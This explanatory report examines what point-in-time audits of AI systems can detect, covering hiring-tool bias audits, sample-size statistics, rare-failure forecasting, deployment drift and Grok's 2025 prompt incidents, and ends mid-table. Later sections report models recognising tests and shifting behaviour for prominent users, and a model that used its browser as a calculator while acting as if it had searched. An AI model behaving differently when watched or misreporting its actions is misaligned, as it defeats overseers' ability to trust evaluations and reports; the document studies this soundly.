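# What point-in-time audits of AI systems can and cannot detect

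## What a point-in-time audit is

A point-in-time audit of an AI system tests one version of that system, during one period, against criteria the auditor wrote down beforehand. Vendors commission such audits of hiring software, academic researchers run them on chatbots, and government institutes test the most capable general models, often before release. The practice shares its name and aims with financial auditing. It is also closely related to the audit studies that social scientists began in the 1960s to check whether employers and lenders obeyed new civil rights laws, as computer scientist Danaé Metaxa explains in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026).

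Current definitions of an audit overlap. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a qualified party who examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and can then assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) offers a shorter description that is more useful for considering what a test can detect. It calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object", where the provider is the company that trains and serves the model.

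Such a claim has four parts. The audited object is the exact configuration the auditor tested: the model, its instructions, its filters and settings, and the interface through which the auditor reached it. The criterion is the written standard, which consists of a measured quantity and, usually, a threshold. The sample is the cases the auditor ran or the records they examined. The date is the day or period of testing. A sentence like "this tool is fair" leaves out all four. Readers can check such a sentence with the questions that *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends to policymakers: what does the claim assert, what did the testers test, and do the two match?

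The object of an audit can change after the audit date, so the finding may not stay true. Brundage and colleagues think that a conclusion that was accurate on the day can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The criterion and the sample also limit what the auditor can find. In *Assessing AI*, a survey of audit methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington non-profit, Bogen (2025) warns that too narrow a scope limits which harms an assessor can detect.

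An audit changes nothing by itself. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information, which regulators, citizen groups and others must then understand and use. Metaxa gives an example in which a regulator did so. Rival airlines noticed their flights missing from search results in SABRE, the booking system that American Airlines developed in 1960, and compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". Bogen cites Gender Shades, a study that compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis products across sex and skin tone. Three major providers afterwards cut the disparities substantially, which the researchers attribute to their choice of one defined metric.

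### A hiring tool, from criterion to verdict

An auditor might want to know whether a tool that sorts job applications selects some groups less often than others. The auditor first chooses a quantity to measure. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most often selected group. PwC (2026), the accounting firm, explains the ratio this way in the summary of an audit it commissioned as an employer, and New York City's hiring law prescribes the same ratio. If a tool advances 30 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

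The auditor then compares the result with a threshold, which in the United States is usually the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as a sign of adverse impact. The invented tool, at 0.75, falls below that threshold. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reported in August that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, had proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain the rule. The law firm Ogletree noted that the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

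With the criterion settled, the auditor needs an object and a sample. For an audit dated 12 February 2026, Idiro Analytics (2026) examined a tool from Phenom, a vendor of recruiting software, using a data set of 12,468,736 applications that Phenom itself provided. The results by sex and by ethnicity, with counts and rates rounded, were these:

| Group | Impact ratio | Selection rate | Applicants (millions) |
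|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.00 | 50.1% | 6.09 |
| Men | 0.97 | 48.5% | 5.60 |
| Asian | 1.00 | 53.3% | 3.31 |
| Black or African American | 0.94 | 50.3% | 2.31 |
| Two or more races | 0.93 | 49.9% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.90 | 48.0% | 1.01 |
| White | 0.87 | 46.2% | 4.07 |

The lowest ratio, 0.87 for white applicants, is above 0.80, so no group in the table shows adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. However, the rows for men and women add up to about 11.69 million applications, which leaves about 780,000 out of the comparison by sex. Neither comparison divides applicants by age, so these figures can't show whether the tool disadvantages people over fifty.

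The last step is a published verdict. In Eightfold's *Responsible AI* (2026), a web page about a March 2026 audit, the vendor reports that its Matching Model passed all three sections, which covered disparate impact, internal governance and risk assessment. Such verdicts can rest on quite different evidence. In *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), the auditing firm BABL AI examined another Eightfold product, AI Interviewer, and used the median score in the data set as the cut-off for calculating each group's rate. Candidates had reported their own gender, but the figures for race and ethnicity came from synthetic data, which is generated for a test rather than collected from applicants. A reader who saw only the ratios would not know that an impact ratio for race meant something different in this audit than it did for Phenom.

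### Who audits, and when

Bogen distinguishes assessors by their relation to the audited company. In an internal (first-party) audit, the company assesses its own product. In a contracted (second-party) audit, the assessor has a contract with the company. In an independent (third-party) audit, the assessors have more distance from the company. In published hiring audits, vendors and employers routinely blur these terms by calling a firm they hired "independent". Eightfold, for instance, states on its *Responsible AI* (2026) page for AI Interviewer that BABL AI's fees are unrelated to the opinion it gives. That is a real safeguard, but the audit is still contracted under Bogen's scheme.

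Internal auditors know the system best and can talk to the people who built it, but their employer decides what they may examine and publish. Bogen warns that companies may choose in advance the methods most likely to make them look good, and cites research finding that they often fail to act on bad results. Diakopoulos prefers to call checks by the product team "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

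A contracted auditor sometimes vouches for a vendor's own testing without testing the tool. Harver, a vendor of hiring assessments, published a summary in which the auditor sets out to determine whether Harver's bias testing meets the audit criteria and whether the company's statements are free from material misstatement.

Independent auditors mostly work from outside, without the firm's cooperation. Metaxa's group collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions about abortion law and compared them with a data set of the actual rules in each US state. Average accuracy was around 78 per cent, but it ranged from 44 per cent for North Dakota to 99 per cent for Vermont. Researchers can do such a study without anyone's permission, but they see the answers and little of what produced them.

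Labels matter less than who picks the systems and the questions, who decides what becomes public, and whether the assessor hopes for more work from the same client. Bogen notes that METR, a research organisation that has tested advanced models together with their developers, has itself said that nobody should mistake this work for meaningful oversight. Roles remain unsettled across the field. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on one class of AI audits, found that over half of the documents specified no explicit auditor role. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* surveys current policy proposals, which range from audits of single uses, through private organisations that certify models, to government approval before release and evaluators embedded inside AI companies. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*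 reported in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit of the most capable models involves.

Timing makes as much difference as independence. Before release, an auditor has to predict how people will use the system and write tests accordingly, but the developer can still fix problems found in testing. Brundage and colleagues cite safety issues that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found in unreleased models and that developers then addressed. Outsiders can audit an unreleased system only if the company invites them or the law requires it to give them access. After release, auditors can examine what the system did with real users, as an audit of millions of job applications does, but any harm in those records has already happened.

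### Why auditors fix the criteria in advance

If the auditor of the hiring tool had looked at the results before choosing a measure, they could have compared applicants by sex, ethnicity or a combination of the two, using several cut-off scores and time windows. If the tool had no real disparity and the auditor made twenty independent comparisons, each with the customary 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. The auditor could then publish the false alarm to discredit the tool or any of the other results to defend it.

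*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the corresponding abuses. Selective outcome reporting means publishing only the favourable or statistically significant results. "HARKing" means forming a hypothesis after seeing the data and presenting it as the original plan. As a remedy, Bogen recommends that evaluators define the range of acceptable results before the test and disclose which version of the system they examined. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires a developer to state what results would have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. The aim is to prevent "goal-post shifting".

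Shared criteria also make results comparable. If two vendors report impact ratios over the same categories, an employer can compare them, and if one vendor reports the same ratio every year, regulators can track it over time. AI auditing mostly lacks shared criteria. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* counted more than 28 auditing approaches aimed at 33 distinct qualities. The review contrasts this with aviation, where third-party auditors must complete training in a common quality-management standard, and concludes that these AI audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits.

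The audited firm can also fairly ask to know the standard before anyone holds it to that standard. When the US Department of Justice settled a case with Meta over discriminatory housing advertisements, the agreement set out the metrics, and a third-party reviewer then checked the company's compliance with them. In the monitorship of the lending company Upstart, the monitor and the company had to decide whether an equally accurate lending model with less disparate impact existed. According to Bogen, they reached an impasse over the proper method, particularly over how to treat statistical uncertainty. Agreeing on a procedure at the outset would have avoided that dispute. However, a firm that knows the test can tune its product to pass it, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors, not the audited companies, to define the criteria, and want safeguards against gaming.

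### Models, versions and names

Describing the audited object requires a few terms. A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. A model version is one fixed set of weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data for a particular purpose. It changes the weights, so it produces a new version.

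Users rarely interact with a model's weights alone. A company that builds a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It may add filters that block certain requests or answers, and it chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into each answer. Any of these can change the answers users get while the weights stay the same. Facchini, who asked models to decide whether to invest in start-ups, sent each request without a system prompt and at a temperature of 0.7 wherever the provider accepted that setting. An investment fund that added its own system prompt to the same model would be using a different system from the one in the audit.

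Most customers and outside auditors reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request names a model, and this name, the model identifier, is often all a customer knows about what is running. Some identifiers are pinned versions, which should always return the same model. OpenAI's "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", for example, includes the date of its snapshot. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer model at any time. If an organisation downloads a model's weights and runs it on its own machines, nobody else can swap the model.

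Published results are often too vague to show exactly what was tested. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 reported test results for 5,816 models and found the same model under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a setting or the prompt format.

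A model name that looks specific can still act as an alias. Facchini tested Google's "gemini-3.7-flash" on 14 September 2026. From 8 October, Google routed requests for that name to another model, gemini-3.8-flash.

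## What one round of testing can establish

If the model offered under a given name doesn't change during an audit, the chance of detecting a failure depends mostly on how often it happens and how many cases the auditor tries. Fifty cases are plenty to detect a fault that affects one answer in six, but they will almost certainly not reveal one that affects one answer in a hundred thousand. At that rate, a chatbot that answers five million questions a day would still give about fifty users a faulty answer daily.

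### Frequent failures and large differences

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes an easy case for a single round of testing. Vendors of legal research software advertised that their tools did not hallucinate (invent facts or citations) because they drew on retrieved documents. Researchers then ran a preregistered evaluation and found hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries. At that rate, an auditor who tried only 25 queries would have had about a 1 per cent chance of seeing no hallucinations.

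One round of testing can just as readily detect differences that are large relative to the noise. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions of the last four US administrations on a scale from −5 to +5. Two runs of the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. All five configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order, and the mean scores of the highest- and lowest-rated administrations were 5.6 points apart, a gap large enough to detect without 30 days of testing.

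An auditor can also establish from a single case that a system is capable of some behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies the asymmetry between finding a failure and finding none. If the auditor's procedure raises a false alarm once in a hundred times, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can produce that output by up to 100. A clean result only limits how often the failure can occur. If the behaviour is rare, a clean result barely changes the odds that the system is capable of it, because a system that misbehaves very rarely would probably have passed too.

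### What a clean result rules out

The limit is easy to derive. Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests of a system that fails at a true rate p. Each test has a chance of 1 − p of coming out clean, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean sheet would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and therefore

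p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. If people then use the system a million times, anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures would be consistent with the audit. The exact version of the calculation, the Clopper-Pearson interval, also gives a lower bound, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this bound is trivially zero when the sample contains no harmful answer.

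Kaur also calculates how often a faulty system would pass with no failures. In the table, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
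| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Today's public test sets are large enough to reliably detect failures that occur once in 100 tests, but not those that occur once in 10,000. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a system below 5 per cent, an auditor needs 299 tests for the more common failures and 29,956 for the rarer ones.

Kaur uses the same arithmetic to defend clean results against critics who dismiss them. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a system fails 1 per cent of the time or 0.5 per cent. Finding no failures in 520 tests multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, which is strong evidence. If the two rates are instead 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the same result multiplies those odds by only 1.3, and one failure in the 520 tests would divide them by 1.5.

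A skilled search can provide more evidence than a longer list of prompts. Kaur imagines an expert whose attempts to provoke harm would succeed 90 per cent of the time against an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. If that expert fails once, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence when the harmful behaviour is rare. A failed attempt provides very little evidence if the expert would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an audit report should state how often the procedure finds the behaviour in a model known to have it. Laboratories routinely build such reference models, but according to Kaur almost none report this rate.

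Published results often omit even the number of tests. Across nine public documents on the most capable models, Kaur found only one harm measure reported with exact counts of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule does not necessarily mean that nothing went wrong. For example, three failures in 1,000 can also round to 0 per cent.

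### How many cases a comparison needs

An auditor who compares two groups faces a harder task than one who looks for a single failure, since both rates carry sampling error. The power of a test is the chance that it detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent power and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. For groups with true rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is

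n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the false-alarm risk and 0.84 to the power. If a hiring tool advances 50 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 applicants per group. The difference enters as a square, so larger gaps are much cheaper to find: rates of 50 and 40 per cent need only about 385 applicants per group.

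Small samples also produce false alarms. If a tool advances exactly half of the applicants in each of two groups, and an auditor has records for 100 people from each group, roughly one such audit in nine would find an impact ratio below four-fifths by chance alone. The Phenom audit, by contrast, covered more than five million applications from women and more than five million from men. If those applications are independent of one another, chance can't plausibly explain the gap of 1.6 percentage points between the two selection rates.

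Comparing failure rates takes many test cases when failures are rare. To tell a 1 per cent failure rate from a 0.5 per cent one with 80 per cent power, an auditor needs 4,670 cases per group, and the eight test sets in Kaur's review are all far smaller. The same requirement applies when an auditor compares two versions of one system.

### When tests are not independent

All of these figures assume that test results are independent, which is rarely true of real test sets. Their writers produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one wording properly tends to handle the others too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly results within a template agree. With 25 prompts per template and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A set of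 1,000 prompts is then equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 1 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Kaur regards using this smaller number in the rule as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the clustering directly.

Shared conditions can cause the same problem without anyone noticing. In Vasilyev's experiment, both runs on a given day listed the items in the same order, but the order changed between days. Scores for the same action differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more between consecutive days than within a day, and Vasilyev attributes most of that increase to the new order. An auditor who had run every test in one sitting would have thought the chatbots were more consistent than they are.

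The result also depends on how many answers are sampled per question, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models. When they took one answer per question, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of the questions. When they drew 10,000 randomised answers per question, 74 per cent of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3 and 17.9 per cent. A reader who sees only the smaller figure may think the model is safe on the other questions, although it gives harmful answers to many of them on rare occasions.

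Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model shows how easy it is to lose track of whether a failure rate counts prompts or answers. The company drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and stated that four prompts had led to a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. From this, Kaur derives a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent. Users receive individual answers, but nobody can calculate the failure rate per answer because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

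Repeating each prompt a few times helps auditors classify it. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) finds that a single answer agrees with the majority verdict from 20 answers on 92.5 per cent of prompts. Three answers per prompt raise agreement to 95 per cent, but would still miss nearly all the rare failures that Angell and colleagues found.

### When the cases differ from real use

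A failure rate applies to the mix of cases on which it was measured. If users' requests come from a different mix, a clean result puts no upper bound on the failure rate users will meet, unless the auditor can argue that the two mixes are alike. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, using two automated measures of text similarity. On both measures, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This evidence is limited because most real queries are harmless, and a test of resistance to misuse ought to look different from them. Real attacks would make a more relevant comparison, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

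Wording alone can change a result. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether chatbots admit to being AI when asked. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. In ambiguous situations, only 31 per cent of people asked directly, and UK AISI found that people's questions were far more diverse than machine-generated ones. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who wants a figure that reflects real use therefore needs wordings from many people, rather than 1,000 variations on the auditor's own. Results can also differ from real use when the auditor tests through an API but the public uses a chat application.

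### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Since few auditors can run enough tests to find a one-in-a-million failure, researchers have tried to predict such failures from smaller samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of an unwanted answer to each test question, even if that answer never appears in the test. They then plot the ten highest probabilities on a scale where extreme values tend to fall on a straight line, and extend the line to the number of questions expected in real use.

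The forecasts were useful but imprecise. When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within one order of magnitude of the truth. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 10,000 counts as a success if the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Across all the test sizes they tried, the forecast for the riskiest question came that close 72 per cent of the time, and it was too low 34 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues also drew the test questions and the "real" questions from the same source, so their results don't cover changes in what users ask.

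Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on less tidy data, using real user prompts labeled "toxic". They estimated the probability that each response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude). They identify two possible causes. The extreme values may bend away from the straight line, or real use may contain a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. In the second case, a better formula won't necessarily help, because common requests may carry little information about rare ones.

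Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until its rare failures follow the forecast line. In two purpose-built settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Developers can do this, but outside auditors have to test the model they are given.

Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures by making a deliberately unsafe variant of the model, collecting its harmful answers, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. This technique, called importance sampling, let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model would need. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do without the unsafe variant by sampling more from half-finished answers that seem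 to be heading towards a failure. Both methods rely on the model's internal signals, which customers and auditors with only API access can't see. Both also estimate failure rates only for the questions the model is given, so an auditor still has to think of the right questions.

### Whether a system behaves the same when tested

Auditors of AI models have some reason to worry that a model will react to them. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, examines whether models respond differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. Transluce, an independent non-profit AI laboratory, published the study in August 2026. The researchers gave Claude models the name, email address and occupation of one of 280 people and kept the task the same. The people fell into four groups of 70: prominent figures in AI, invented employees of the same organisations, celebrities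 from other fields, and ordinary members of the public.

The average effects were small. With prominent AI figures, the model was 1.4 percentage points less confident than with ordinary users that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident of solving hard problems. It graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of 10 for them, and refused their borderline requests about as often on average. Some individuals produced larger shifts. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5.0 points. In a later comparison across 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with ordinary users, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount.

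Most audits could not distinguish a shift of one or two points from noise. By the formula above, an auditor would need some 20,000 cases per group to detect a change of 1.4 points in a yes-or-no outcome near 50 per cent. The finding matters more for audits in which a few well-known researchers question a model under their own names, or invented people and companies replace real ones. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured answers to fixed questions, including the model's predictions about itself, so the study does not show how much a model's conduct would change in a long and consequential task. The researchers also chose the prominent figures with a focus on safety specialists rather than at random.

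Other researchers have measured whether models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from both and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.50. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations.

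Researchers in these studies asked the model directly whether it was being tested, so the results measure its ability to recognise a test. Li and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, and they acknowledge that a model might not answer honestly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking afterwards does not show whether the model recognised the test while working on the original task.

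A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts an audit only if the model acts on it, and the evidence on whether models do so conflicts. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In an experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, adjusting a model's internal representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on behaviour, and by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A high recognition score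 is therefore a reason to check an audit result, but it does not prove the result wrong.

Some evaluators have already withheld conclusions because of this risk. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), the company chose not to publish full results from a set of extreme scenarios. The model had often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent real situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of another advanced model for the same reason.

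Evaluators could do this because the models had written that they recognised the test. Zhong and colleagues found that the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity or a possible test in fewer than 3 per cent of their reasoning records, although their behaviour still shifted. The older GLM-4.6 had mentioned the user's identity in 64 per cent. An auditor who finds no such remark in a current model's reasoning has therefore learned little about whether the model recognised the test.

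Test recognition also weakens the asymmetry between finding harmful behavior and not finding it. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because nothing real is at stake. A harmful action in a test still proves that the model can produce it, but not that it would do so with real users.

### Sampling real use

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that testing environments are not enough and that auditors must find a way to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Records of real use would deal with two problems, because they contain the cases users bring and the model has few cues that anyone is testing it. But they show a failure only after a user has encountered it, and Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who leads Transluce, objects that examining random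 interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems.

In the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues tried to get around this objection by using real ChatGPT conversations between users and an older model. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and the researchers counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 identified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at what happened after release.

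Across three releases, the predicted rates generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Where a rate changed by at least half after release, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. It also predicted one behaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attributed this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

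That behaviour, "calculator hacking", also provides the best evidence against Steinhardt's objection. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues showed in retrospect that an automated review of simulated conversations would have found it before release. They call this evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. Outside auditors can attempt something similar with public collections of conversations, but when the researchers used one from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

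Replaying old conversations can't detect every failure. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Old conversations also contain few requests that would use abilities only the new model has, so Steinhardt's objection still applies to failures involving those abilities.

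## How deployed systems change and how outsiders can tell

An audit result can go out of date the next day, even if the auditor tested enough cases from a realistic mix. Several layers of software sit between a user's request and the answer, and the provider can change any of them without telling the auditor.

### The layers that can change

A deployed system's weights change whenever the provider fine-tunes the model or swaps in a newer one. The system prompt, filters and default settings can each change separately. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with a new safety filter. The weights were unchanged, according to company documents that Facchini reviewed. A refusal rate measured in early June may therefore have been wrong by July.

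A live system's settings are hard to check even when the company publishes its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) read the code X has released for its recommendation system. One factor lowers the ranking of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and its default value is 0.75. X can override that value in the live system, so readers of the code can't tell how strongly the factor affects rankings in practice. If a chatbot can search the web or read a company's files, its answers will also change as the web and the files do, even if nobody changes the chatbot itself.

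Large providers run the same model on many servers, so they have to route each request to one of them and decide how precisely the servers calculate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in both routing and precision in August 2025. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for much longer inputs, and some users got worse answers. A routine change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. The share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. An auditor who tested Sonnet 4 through Google's cloud would have learned almost nothing about the fault affecting Anthropic's direct customers.

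The precision problem arose because some steps of the calculation ran in a 16-bit number format and others in a 32-bit format, and the two could give different results for which word was most likely to come next. The most likely word then sometimes dropped out. When Anthropic's engineers rewrote this code and removed an earlier workaround, they exposed a second fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes gave completely wrong results. The company's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints prompted the investigation. Later problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also had "specific technical causes", according to a company statement in Fortune (2026).

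Facchini groups changes by what happens to the model behind the name. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under that name but serves it differently, for instance with a new filter or on different hardware, so an old audit result describes the same weights under conditions that no longer hold. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model, so the old result describes a different model from the one customers are using. An outsider usually can't tell which has happened, because in both cases the answers change while the name stays the same.

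### Grok's system prompt in 2025

The system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, changed three times in 2025 without announcement. The February change made Grok briefly block results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for making the change without approval.

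In May, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone had bypassed xAI's review process and edited Grok's prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to add checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts so that the public could comment on every change.

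These measures did not prevent the third incident. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that an update to another part of the software late on 7 July had brought outdated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI held responsible, one of which told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said this led the chatbot to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the company blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model.

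That account may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had also edited its public prompt over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect." A careful outsider could have spotted that edit. The outdated instructions reached Grok by another route, which suggests that outsiders can't rely on a published prompt to show everything a model receives.

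A test of Grok during one randomly chosen hour of 2025 would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of falling within those 16 hours. If xAI was right about the cause, testing the model without X's instructions would not have revealed the problem.

### What providers promise

To find out how much warning customers can expect, Facchini examined the public documentation, policies and terms of six companies on 29 October 2026. Five develop models: OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The sixth, Together AI, hosts models from other developers. Facchini classified 43 passages with help from a language model. No second person classified them, so it is unknown whether another reader would have agreed.

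The notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months:

| Company | Stated notice | Notice in a recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (mistral-large-2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models studied |
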